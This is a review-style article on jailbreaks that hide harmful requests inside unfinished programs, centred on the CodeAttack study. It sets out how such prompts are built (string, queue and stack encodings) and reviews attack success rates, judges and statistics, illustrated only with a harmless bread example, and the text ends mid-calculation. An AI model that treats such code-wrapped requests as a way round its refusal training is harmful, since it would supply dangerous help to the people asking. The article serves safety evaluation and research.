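# Harmful requests embedded in code-completion tasks

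## Code completion and how models learn to refuse

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation, answer questions and decline requests for harmful help. Most people write to such a model in ordinary sentences, but they can also give it an unfinished program and ask it to fill in the missing parts, which is called code completion. The same request can be made either way. Someone who wants to bake bread can ask for a recipe, or can write a few lines of Python in which a variable holds the words "how to bake bread" and an empty list is meant for the steps. A capable model fills the list with instructions about flour, yeast and oven heat, and the result is a recipe written as Python strings.

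The choice makes no difference when the question is about bread, but it matters when the model would refuse the question in plain language. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) placed harmful questions in programs and, using the most effective form for each of eight models, got harmful answers at least 80% of the time. The usual explanation for results like this starts with the different ways models learn to program and to refuse.

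### Learning code, learning to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. It learns to program in this stage too, because code makes up a large part of the text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining mixture of 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 35.47% are code, slightly more than the share from English web pages. The share of code varies by developer.

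Much of this code comes from public repositories. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) traces the code in OLMo 2, a model with openly documented training data, to permissively licensed projects on the hosting site GitHub. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two other sources, web pages that contain code and synthetic collections that attach summaries, commit messages and task descriptions to programs. Even without these additions, real programs contain a lot of prose in comments, names and messages to the user. A model trained on billions of such files has had ample opportunity to learn that a sentence means the same thing inside a program as outside one.

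Refusal training comes in the second stage. Ren and colleagues name methods including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, also list direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. If the examples include harmful requests with polite refusals, the model learns to recognise and decline such requests.

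Models acquire a tendency to refuse, which further training can undo. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measures the probability that a model opens its reply to a harmful request with one of 22 stock refusal phrases. Across five models, fine-tuning on harmful examples reduced that probability from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

The second stage uses far less data than the first, and of a different kind. Large commercial developers seldom publish the details, but *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which documents a family of open Portuguese models, gives a full breakdown. The models' supervised stage uses about 874 million tokens, of which 80.1% are for general instruction following and 0.3% for coding. A later stage uses 28,437 preference pairs, sorted into harmful and harmless, with no separate category for code. This is a small project, and its proportions can't be assumed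 to hold for frontier models, but researchers have described a similar general pattern in work on larger models. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, observed that most safety work dealt with questions and answers in natural language. Ren and colleagues made the same point a year later, citing the hostile prompts that testers write by hand as an example. Both groups relied on published accounts and had no access to the training data of the commercial models they tested.

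A request for malicious software is a different problem from a harmful question embedded in a code-completion task. Someone who asks for a program that locks a stranger's files wants working software, and the danger is in running it. With an embedded question, nobody needs to run the program, because any harm is in the sentences the model writes into it. Research does not always separate the two problems. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) sorted the requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, into seven types of harm, including malware. An average over AdvBench therefore mixes requests for harmful prose with some requests for harmful code.

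### Two ways for safety training to fail

A jailbreak is an input written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two types of failure to explain why jailbreaks work, and later work uses its vocabulary.

The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for several things at once, such as continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe, and a prompt can make these conflict. For example, if a developer has trained a cooking assistant to attach an allergy warning to every recipe, and a user asks for a bread recipe in exactly twelve words, the assistant can hardly keep to the limit and include the warning. It will follow whichever habit training made stronger.

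The second is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not reach. Suppose that the same assistant learned its allergy warnings only from recipes in ordinary English. A user asks for the bread recipe as entries in a Python list. The assistant knows Python from pretraining, so it produces a good list, but it leaves out the warning. It does so because it never learned to include warnings in lists, not because something else outweighed the warning.

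Wei and colleagues' evidence for the second type came partly from Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and labelled the answers by hand. In one Base64 condition, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests, compared with 3% in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. The more capable model was therefore less safe on this input. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

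This explanation is persuasive but not proven. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that with closed models they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Without knowing what the safety data contained, one can explain almost any successful jailbreak after the fact as mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the idea and adds that safety training tends to overfit the patterns in its data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. The two types of failure can also occur together. Code may lie outside the safety data, and a model may also put finishing a program ahead of checking for harm, as the completion-priority hypothesis holds.

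### Measuring refusals

Nearly every study in this area reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive an answer judged harmful. Lower is safer. For n requests,

ASR = (1/n) × [J(q₁, r₁) + J(q₂, r₂) + … + J(qₙ, rₙ)]

where qᵢ is a harmful request, rᵢ is the model's answer, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful answer to that request and 0 for anything else. If 130 of 520 requests draw a harmful answer, the rate is 25%. The judge compares the answer with the original question, whatever program the question was wrapped in.

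Some studies allow several attempts per request and count a success if any attempt works, which can greatly raise the reported success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of p = 0.01, where a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time but at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, with no change in the model or the method. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates could also shift the rate by up to 30% under the simple judges used in earlier work.

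The judge may be a person, a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. With a phrase list, the simplest kind, any response without a stock refusal such as an apology counts as a success. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. Phrase matching gave the same verdict as the experts in 56.0% of cases, GPT-4 in 90.3% and Llama-3-70B in 90.7%. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, so the best judges were not far below human agreement.

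A poor method of judging answers can make failed attacks look successful. Nguyen and colleagues tested harmful requests translated into languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when measured by phrase matching, but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers using a guide. For one of the models tested, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) had already found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that earlier judges overstated success, and that prompts which get past refusals often make the answers worse.

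The warning applies with some force to code completion, since a model can fill in a program and still provide nothing useful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a set of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini to eight jailbreak methods, including CodeAttack. None of the answers were refusals, but human labelers marked only 73 as successful. Code-completion answers are also harder to judge because the text is split up inside a program, so Ren and colleagues extracted it before passing it to their judge.

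For these reasons, comparing percentages from two papers supports only limited conclusions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison is fair only if the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its own quantity accurately. The first condition is not met when one rate is for a single attempt and the other is for the best of many attempts. The second may not be met when the papers use judges with different error rates.

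The choice of requests matters as well, and three sets recur.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, which it describes as 500 harmful strings that a model should never output and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Later users, including Ren and colleagues, count 520 behaviours. Studies of code completion draw on these behaviours, which cover misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice. Many are near-duplicates, so Nguyen and colleagues used a reduced set of 50.

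HarmBench is broader. Of its 510 behaviours, 200 are self-contained requests like those in AdvBench, 100 come with background text, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 110 include an image. Its seven topics include chemical and biological weapons, harassment, and cybercrime.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, and Chao and colleagues matched each to a harmless request on the same topic. The harmless requests let a tester check for over-refusal, which the attack success rate alone would miss because a model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible result. JailbreakBench is not independent of the other sets, since 18% of its harmful behaviours came from AdvBench and another 27% came from HarmBench and a related competition.

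### From split strings to unfinished programs

The idea of writing a request as a program predates CodeAttack. In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that models that follow instructions well behave a little like computers. These models can store a value under a name, join two strings, carry out steps in order, and choose between branches. In a harmless demonstration, the researchers gave ChatGPT two fragments that together asked for a Twitter thread on inflation, and it joined them and wrote the thread.

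They then tried harmful requests in 25 scenarios. Splitting the text got past OpenAI's safeguards in 92% of the scenarios where a plain request had failed. That figure excludes scams and fake product praise, because plain requests for those had gone through every time. The safeguards were largely filters on the prompt and the output, so the experiment bears less directly on refusal training than later ones do.

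Yuan and colleagues tested ciphers and character codes in a framework they called CipherChat. When English requests were written as ASCII codes, the numbers that computers use for letters, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers 23.7% of the time and GPT-4 did so 72.1% of the time, averaged over 11 topics. Ciphers that the researchers invented, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, did not work. Both findings fit mismatched generalization, which requires an input that the model can read but has not learned to treat with caution.

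An unfamiliar encoding cannot explain a third finding. Yuan and colleagues also included sample unsafe answers in their prompts and told the model that it was taking part in a cipher conversation. When they kept these elements but left the text in ordinary English, GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of requests about crime, compared with 1.0% when they kept the sample answers but removed the cipher framing. Ren and colleagues raised a further doubt, that an enciphered sentence keeps its original meaning and so may be less unusual for a model than it looks to a person. They used code instead because it is plentiful in pretraining data and further from ordinary prose than enciphered text is.

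Ding and colleagues had used code completion a few months earlier. Their system, ReNeLLM, rewrites a harmful request and places it in one of three everyday tasks: completing code, filling in a table or continuing a text. They started with code completion because code is common in training data, and derived the other two tasks from it. They also tested code completion alone, without rewriting the requests, on the 520 AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as judge.

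| Model | Plain request | Same request in a code-completion task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.9% | 95.4% |
| Claude-1 | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.4% | 14.8% |
| Claude-2 | 0.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This weakness had therefore been documented before 2024, at least in some models. The same task that got GPT-3.5 to comply rarely worked on any of the three Llama 2 models. Ding and colleagues used a fixed version of each task and did not vary how the program stored the request, so we cannot tell from their results whether the more resistant models would resist harmful requests in code generally or only those written this way.

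## The CodeAttack experiment of 2024

Ren and colleagues varied the form of the program, which Ding and colleagues had kept fixed, by storing the same harmful requests in three different ways. They gave each version to the same eight models. Their paper appeared in August 2024 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and a version also circulates under the title *Exploring Safety Generalization Challenges of Large Language Models via Code*.

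Llama 2 7B had answered almost none of the AdvBench requests in Ding and colleagues' task, but it gave harmful answers to 88% of them in one version of CodeAttack. The model's earlier resistance depended on how the program was written and did not extend to harmful requests in code generally.

### The three parts of the task

A CodeAttack prompt is a short, unfinished program with three parts. The first stores the request as data, which the researchers call input encoding. The second is a function with no body, which the model has to complete with code that turns the data back into a sentence. The program then uses that sentence as the task. The third is an empty structure, such as a list, for the steps of an answer. Only the stored words change between requests, so a tester can convert a whole test set automatically.

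The string encoding stores an entire request, such as the harmless "Explain how to bake bread", in one variable. Anyone who glances at the program can read the request, and the function that recovers it does almost no processing.

A queue releases items in the order they were added. The program adds the five words one at a time, starting with "Explain" and ending with "bread". They still appear in the right order on the page, but each word is on its own line with code around it. The function joins the words in the same order to recover the request.

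In a stack, as in a pile of plates, the last item added is the first one removed. The words have to be added in reverse for the sentence to come out correctly, so a person reading down the page sees "bread bake to how Explain". The model has to account for this reversal, take off all five words and join them.

A model that follows the program correctly gets the same sentence whichever encoding the program uses, and fills the list with the same recipe. If the request is harmful, a large difference in results between encodings must come from how the program stores the words, because the question is the same.

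Ren and colleagues expected the stack to weaken refusals most, based on the reasoning behind mismatched generalization. They ranked the string as closest to prose, followed by the queue and then the stack, but they based this ranking on intuition and did not measure the distances. The stack is also harder to read than the string, so switching from the string to the stack changes both how unfamiliar the request looks and how much skill the model needs to recover it.

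### Models, requests and judge

Three of the eight models came from OpenAI: GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, 0613 and 1106, named for their release dates in June and November 2023. Two came from Anthropic, Claude 2 and the lighter Claude Instant 1, which appears in the results as Claude-1. The other three were Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and its CodeLlama 70B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code.

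Each model received all 520 AdvBench requests in each encoding, written in Python. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token. They allowed one attempt per request, so the rates for a single encoding were not raised by repeated tries.

*Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) counts 29 requests about databases and 24 about bombs among AdvBench's near-duplicates. If models were weak on one of these clusters, the repetition would inflate the attack's success rate. Ren and colleagues later reran the string and queue versions on four models, using a reduced set of 50 distinct requests. Every rate was within four percentage points of the figure for the full set, which suggests that the repetition did not inflate the results.

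GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a method from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). It was given the usage policy, the original request, the answer and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that score 5, so a vague or half-useful answer does not count.

To check GPT-4's accuracy as a judge, Ren and colleagues asked people to assess three models' answers to 50 requests each. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the human assessors in 95% of cases for GPT-4-1106, 96% for CodeLlama and 98% for Claude 2. But the check left out GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and both Llama 2 chat models, the models that the researchers later described as misreading the stack. We therefore know least about how accurately GPT-4 judged garbled answers, which were the most important ones to check.

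### What the models did

The table gives the attack success rate for each model. The last column shows the rates for CipherChat, an earlier framework by Yuan and colleagues, which Ren and colleagues ran on the same requests.

| Model | String | Queue | Stack | CipherChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% | 5% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 22% | 28% | 80% | 39% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 12% | 32% | 81% | 19% |
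| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% | 0% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% | 4% |
| Average, as printed | 51% | 68% | 78% | 9% |

The eight printed stack figures average 77.4%, which would round to 77%, but rounding in the individual figures could account for the difference.

These rates are far higher than those for plain requests. When the researchers put AdvBench requests to GPT-4-1106 and Claude 2 in ordinary English, neither model gave any harmful answers. Even with the string encoding, which leaves the request fully readable, Claude 2 gave harmful answers about a quarter of the time. For GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama, putting the request in a variable inside an unfinished program overcame most refusals, and the more elaborate encodings did no better.

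CipherChat scored 9%, compared with 51% for the weakest form of CodeAttack. CipherChat is a family of methods, and Ren and colleagues chose the variant called SelfCipher, in which Yuan and colleagues present a conversation as cipher but write it in ordinary English. The choice was fair, since SelfCipher had been the strongest variant in almost all of the original tests. But the result doesn't compare code with ciphers, or show how models treat AdvBench requests in Morse code or ASCII.

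SelfCipher also did much worse here than in its original tests. GPT-4's rate was 39% on AdvBench, down from 70.9% on the original requests about crime, and GPT-3.5's was 5%, down from 38.2%. The requests, the sample answers in the prompt and the judging instructions all differed, and any of these could have lowered the rates.

For four other jailbreak methods, Ren and colleagues copied published figures. Most of these match the figures in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), which used 50 requests instead of 520 and combined the results of at least three trials. The extra trials favour the older methods, but CodeAttack is still far ahead on the Claude models, where no older method exceeded 4%. On GPT-4-0613, the comparison depends on how CodeAttack encodes the request. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, had reached 54%, well above CodeAttack's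 22% with a string and 28% with a queue.

### The "more than 80%" claim

According to the abstract, CodeAttack bypasses the safety guardrails of all models more than 80% of the time, and Ren and colleagues describe the weakness as universal on their project page. No single encoding succeeded more than 80% of the time on every model, though these claims could easily be read that way. The string encoding passed 80% on three models, and the queue and stack encodings each did so on five. The stack encoding had the highest average but reached only 54% on Llama 2 7B.

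The claim holds only if we take the best encoding for each model: the string for GPT-3.5 and Claude-1, the queue for the two Llama 2 chat models, and the stack for Claude 2 and both versions of GPT-4. CodeLlama was equally vulnerable to the string and the queue. The eight rates chosen this way average 87%. Even then, the rate for GPT-4-0613 is exactly 80%, not above it. The distinction matters little, because with 520 requests the sampling error at this level is about three percentage points in either direction.

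The choice of encoding matters more. Each rate comes from one attempt per request, but finding the best of three encodings for a model takes three runs through the test set. "More than 80%" therefore fairly describes each model's vulnerability to the most effective encoding tested. The averages of 51%, 68% and 78% are better guides to the rate to expect from one fixed prompt on an untested model, but only for models of that period. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested the 2024 prompts on eight mostly newer models and found an average of 28.25%.

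### Did stranger encodings work better?

Ren and colleagues also concluded from the averages that safety training carries over less well the further the encoded request is from natural language. The average success rate rose from string to queue and again from queue to stack, but it did so in only three of the eight models, Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4. The rate fell at both steps for GPT-3.5 and Claude-1. It peaked at the queue for the two Llama 2 chat models, and for CodeLlama it stayed level and then dropped.

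The average attack success rate rises because of a few large jumps. From the string to the queue, the rate rose by 55 and 50 points on the two Llama 2 chat models, which together made up about three-quarters of the net increase across all eight models. From the queue to the stack, it rose by about 50 points each on GPT-4-0613, GPT-4-1106 and Claude 2, and fell on the other five.

Among the exceptions, GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 already gave harmful answers to around nine requests in ten with the string, so they had little room to get worse. Ren and colleagues explained the falls by observing that the weaker models had trouble understanding the task when it came as a stack, and tended to mistake the first word of the request for the whole request. In the bread example, "Explain" goes into the stack last, so it is on top. A model that removes only that word takes "Explain" as its whole task, and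 may fill the list with general tips on giving clear explanations. The judge would find nothing harmful in such an answer, even if the request had been harmful.

This is plausible for Llama 2 7B, which fell from 88% to 54%. It fits CodeLlama less well. The researchers describe CodeLlama as better at code than Llama 2 70B, yet it fell by 11 points, more than GPT-3.5 or Claude-1. CodeLlama may also have misread some stacks, or it may have refused more of them, and the published rates do not distinguish between the two.

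### Counting a misunderstanding as safety

The answers that do not count towards the attack success rate include refusals, but also answers in which the model completed the program with something harmless, and answers in which it never worked out what the request was. If a misread request never leads to a harmful answer, the rate is the product of two others:

attack success rate = (share of requests understood) × (share of understood requests answered harmfully)

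If Llama 2 7B understood every queue and was just as willing to answer the stacks it understood, it would have had to understand about 61% of the stacks to produce the 54% in the table, since 0.61 × 0.88 ≈ 0.54. Its refusal training would then have contributed nothing to the improvement. If it understood every stack, the whole improvement would come from something other than failed comprehension, such as more refusals. Ren and colleagues did not report how many stacks each model understood, so the contribution of each cause is unknown.

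The distinction between refusing a dangerous question and misreading it may not matter much for the harm a particular model can do today, because neither produces a dangerous answer. It matters when a developer makes the model better at programming, because a refusal learned in training might survive the change, but protection that comes from poor programming will not. CodeAttack's results fit this concern. GPT-4 and Claude 2 resisted the string version of the attack better than any other model, but the stack version's success rates against them were among the highest in the table.

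Excluding invalid replies can also reverse a comparison between two models. Yuan and colleagues checked by hand how many replies were valid, meaning natural and relevant to the question. When requests were written in ASCII codes, 48% of GPT-3.5's replies were valid, compared with all of GPT-4's. Across all replies about crime, GPT-3.5 looks much safer, with 37.2% unsafe compared with 68.3% for GPT-4. But if all the unsafe replies were valid, about 78% of GPT-3.5's valid replies were unsafe, which is worse than GPT-4. The validity figures come from samples of only 50 replies, which is too few to establish which model was less safe but enough to cast doubt on GPT-3.5's apparent advantage.

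Dividing by the number of understood requests can also mislead when that number is small. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) tested requests for hazardous code disguised by shifting their letters. Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded 4 of 100 and produced hazardous code for 3, which is 3% of all requests but 75% of those it decoded. With the request reworded, it decoded 84 and produced hazardous code for only 4. The 75% therefore poorly predicted how often the model would comply once it could decode most requests, although the rewording may itself have affected how often it complied.

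An attack can have a low success rate because the model is weak or because it is well defended. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) tested harmful requests that another language model had rewritten as mathematics, and found success rates of 13–32% for GPT-5 and 21–45% for the much older Vicuna-13B. The paper attributes Vicuna's result to weak mathematical reasoning, whereas GPT-5 was also among the more robust models when requests were not encoded.

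Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by recording misunderstandings separately, as Wei and colleagues had already done with their "unclear" label. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) sorted answers to spoken requests into refusals, harmful answers and deflections, their term for replies that neither refuse nor address the question. When the speaker mixed two languages other than English, one model, Audio Flamingo 3, gave only slightly more harmful answers (27.8%, up from 23.6%), but its refusals fell from 66.4% to 44.7%. Deflections made up most of the difference, so the success rate alone would not have shown most of the drop in refusals.

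The same pattern appears in written text. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), refusals made up 70.1% of smaller models' non-harmful responses in English, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages. Many of the rest were unusable responses.

For CodeAttack, Ren and colleagues published no test of how often models correctly recover harmless requests from a stack, though one would have been simple to run. If a model recovers "Explain how to bake bread" 95 times out of 100, misreading cannot account for much of its safety on harmful requests of similar length, but if it succeeds only 60 times, misreading could account for a great deal. Without such a test, the lower stack figures for Llama 2 cannot be credited to its safety training.

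## Which features of the code prompt matter

Ren and colleagues proposed two explanations for CodeAttack's success. According to the distance hypothesis, a model refuses less reliably the less a request resembles the examples in its safety training. According to completion priority, a model given unfinished code prioritizes finishing it over checking for harm. The researchers then tested four models on 50 requests, changing one feature of the prompt at a time. Some changes had large effects, but most of those effects fit both explanations.

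### What each explanation predicts

The distance hypothesis is a more specific form of mismatched generalization, in which refusals weaken gradually as prompts look less like the safety training data. It assumes that these data contain little code, and Meta's reports on its own models support that assumption. *Llama 2* (2023) lists the styles of hostile question that annotators wrote for safety training, including misspellings, metaphors, role play and languages other than English. The list is open-ended but does not mention code. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) reused the Llama 2 fine-tuning data for programming models and noted that it contained few code-related tasks.

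If distance is what matters, an unfamiliar form should weaken refusals whether or not the program is finished. Suppose a complete, working program stores the question "how to bake bread" in a variable, and a user asks the model to answer it. The distance hypothesis still predicts that a model would refuse a harmful question less often in this form than in ordinary prose. It also predicts that safety examples written in code would help, because they would shorten the distance.

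Completion priority predicts that a model will refuse an encoded request more often when the program containing it is finished than when part of the program is missing. Familiar code should also be at least as risky as unfamiliar code, since a model would learn to finish programs mainly from the kinds it has seen most.

Completion priority explains harmful answers only if the model prioritizes completing the program as its author intended. A model that receives a harmful request could fill the empty list with steps for baking bread, and the program would be just as complete. Ren and colleagues describe this tendency as putting accuracy in code generation ahead of safety.

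The most direct test would keep the encoded request the same and vary only whether the prompt left anything to complete. The published comparisons do not do this. Most replace some English with code, which makes the prompt both less like ordinary prose and more like ordinary programming. Ren and colleagues said they included a function for the model to write both to move the prompt away from the safety data and to strengthen the model's tendency to complete the code. A result that both explanations predict cannot favour either one. Success rates also do not show whether the model noticed the harm, which measurements of its internal activations address more directly.

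### Six comparisons on 50 requests

The table shows the attack success rate before and after each change. A dash marks a model with no reported result for that test.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 | GPT-4-1106 | Claude-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function instead of comment to recover the request (string) | 94% → 90% | 60% → 92% | 2% → 12% | 2% → 24% |
| Function instead of comment to recover the request (queue) | 88% → 90% | 74% → 86% | 4% → 32% | 34% → 36% |
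| List instead of comment to specify the answer (string) | 82% → 90% | 42% → 92% | 6% → 12% | 10% → 24% |
| C++ instead of Python (string) | 90% → 90% | 92% → 92% | 12% → 16% | 24% → 72% |
| Go instead of Python (string) | 90% → 92% | 92% → 96% | 12% → 40% | 24% → 74% |
| Unrelated harmless code added (queue) | – | – | 32% → 42% | 36% → 54% |

GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to at least 82% of the requests in every condition, so its results show little about which features matter. Claude-1's rate of harmful answers could change only when comments replaced some of the code. Most of the evidence therefore comes from GPT-4-1106 and Claude 2.

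With 50 requests, each answer is worth two percentage points, so a handful of answers can produce what looks like a substantial difference. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out the usual way to check. For two independent samples of n requests with success rates p₁ and p₂, it divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

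Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. The formula relies on an approximation that works best with large samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the approximation understated uncertainty, and intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. A z close to 1.96 from 50 requests is therefore weak evidence.

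### Functions, lists and comments

Ren and colleagues tested how much the function that recovers the request matters by replacing it with an English comment. In the bread example, the comment would tell the model to work out the task from the stored words instead of having it write code to do so. With string encoding, Claude 2 gave 1 harmful answer out of 50 with the comment and 12 out of 50 with the function. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 3.5).

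When the prompt used comments, Claude-1 tended to add ethical steps to its answers. GPT-4 and Claude 2 more often replaced the harmful task with a harmless one, such as a list of healthy eating habits in place of a fake news article. In these cases, the models still completed the code but changed its subject.

A simple version of completion priority does not easily explain this behaviour, because the program was unfinished in both conditions, yet the models usually found a safe way to finish it in the comment condition. Completion priority could still explain the difference if writing a function engages the habit of accurate completion more strongly than following a comment does. The distance hypothesis does not need this extra assumption, since an English comment looks more like the text in safety training. A more mundane possible explanation is that a prose instruction to work out the task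 leaves the model more freedom to reinterpret it.

The results with queue encoding complicate both accounts. For Claude 2, the function raised the rate only from 34% to 36%, a difference of one request. For GPT-4-1106, it had a larger effect with the queue than with the string, raising the rate from 4% to 32%. The function's effect therefore varied with both the encoding and the model.

With comments alone, changing the string to a queue had already raised Claude 2's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 34%. Perhaps splitting up the words and adding the function weakened the same refusals, so the second change had little further effect. But 36% was not a general ceiling for Claude 2, because the stack got harmful answers to 84% of the full set of requests. If more distance always meant fewer refusals, the function should have had some visible effect.

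In another test, the researchers replaced the empty list for the answer with a comment asking for detailed steps. Claude 2's rate was 10% with the comment and 24% with the list, a difference of seven requests (z ≈ 1.9). GPT-4-1106's rate was 6% with the comment and 12% with the list (z ≈ 1.1). Claude-1 had the largest difference, with 42% for the comment and 92% for the list. That difference is too large to plausibly be chance, but it shows only that the list mattered a great deal for one of the weaker models.

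The list may also have affected how GPT-4 scored the answers. Only answers with the highest harmfulness score counted as successes, and a list with places for several steps encourages fuller answers. The comment version could have produced shorter, vaguer answers without more refusals. GPT-4 also scored text extracted from the output structure, which the comment version lacks.

If the judge missed more harmful answers in one version than in the other, the comparison would not meet the accuracy requirement that Chouldechova and colleagues set. Human labels for both versions would show how much of the 14-point rise on Claude 2 was real.

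### Python, C++ and Go

Changing the programming language had the largest effect on Claude 2. Its rate was 24% in Python and 74% in Go, with the same requests stored as strings. The rise on GPT-4-1106 was smaller, from 12% to 40%, but also too large to attribute to chance (z ≈ 3.4).

Ren and colleagues concluded that safety behaviour carries over less well to less popular languages. They cited public collections of code in which Go is rarer than Python and C++. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes one such collection, with 191 gigabytes of Python, 193 of C++ and 118 of Go. It also lists 54 gigabytes of Python, 291 of C++ and 20 of Go in the data behind AlphaCode, a model for competitive programming.

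These sizes, the evidence offered for the rarity explanation, fit the results for GPT-4-1106, whose rate changed little in C++ and much more in Go. They don't fit Claude 2, whose rate rose 48 points to 72% in C++, almost as high as in Go. C++ is about as plentiful as Python in The Stack and more than five times as plentiful in the AlphaCode data, so rarity cannot account for the rise if Claude 2's training data had similar proportions. Neither collection is a record of that data, though, and its proportions could have been different.

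Another problem is that the distance hypothesis concerns safety data, while the collections show how common each language is in pretraining code. If safety training contained almost no code in any language, Python, C++ and Go would all have been unfamiliar. The hypothesis could still hold if refusals learned from prose carry over better to Python because it reads more like English. C++ and Go both use more punctuation and type declarations, so this would explain Claude 2's results better than rarity does, but the published comparisons did not test it.

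Completion priority also doesn't easily explain the differences between programming languages. If models learned from their training code to put completion first, the habit should be at least as strong in a common language as in a rare one. But Claude 2 and GPT-4-1106 were both safest in Python, which is more common than Go in both collections. Ren and colleagues' two conclusions are therefore in some tension, because they thought prompts became more dangerous as they came closer to the code seen in training, but also as the programming language became less common in it.

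The translations may have changed more than the language. The researchers wrote the prompts in Python and had GPT-4 translate them. Their published Go example includes code for running tasks concurrently, which the Python version lacks. Some of the effect could come from this added complexity. A fair test would use several translations of each prompt, matched as closely as possible.

Two years later, Liang and colleagues tested their own method on Llama 3.3 70B in four languages, and it succeeded 98% of the time in Python, Julia and Java and 96% in Go. Julia makes up only 3 gigabytes of The Stack, about a sixtieth of Python's share, yet its success rate was the same. This is weaker evidence against the rarity explanation than it seems, because the Python rate was already so close to 100% that a rarer language could hardly raise it. A model that refused most of the Python prompts would have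 been a better test.

The number of attempts is slightly more informative. Liang and colleagues needed an average of 1.18 attempts in Python, compared with 1.44 in Julia and 1.58 in Go and Java. If rarer languages weakened refusals, those languages should have required fewer attempts. Liang and colleagues attribute Python's lower figure to its prominence in pretraining data, which is nearly the reverse of the 2024 explanation. However, another language model wrote their prompts, and it may have been better at writing Python. Their results are a reason not to assume that the large effect of programming language on Claude 2 applies to other models.

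### The test with unrelated code

In the main experiment they offered in support of completion priority, Ren and colleagues added a harmless sorting algorithm, unrelated to the request, to the prompt. They reasoned that this would make the prompt more like the code in a model's training data, and so strengthen the model's tendency to complete it.

With queue encoding, Claude 2's success rate rose from 36% to 54%, and GPT-4-1106's rose from 32% to 42%. The researchers called the increase significant, but they did not publish a statistical test. Out of 50 requests, these percentages mean a rise from 18 harmful answers to 27 for Claude 2, and from 16 to 21 for GPT-4-1106. Treating each pair as independent samples gives:

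Claude 2: z = (0.54 − 0.36) / √[(0.36 × 0.64)/50 + (0.54 × 0.46)/50] = 0.18 / 0.098 ≈ 1.8

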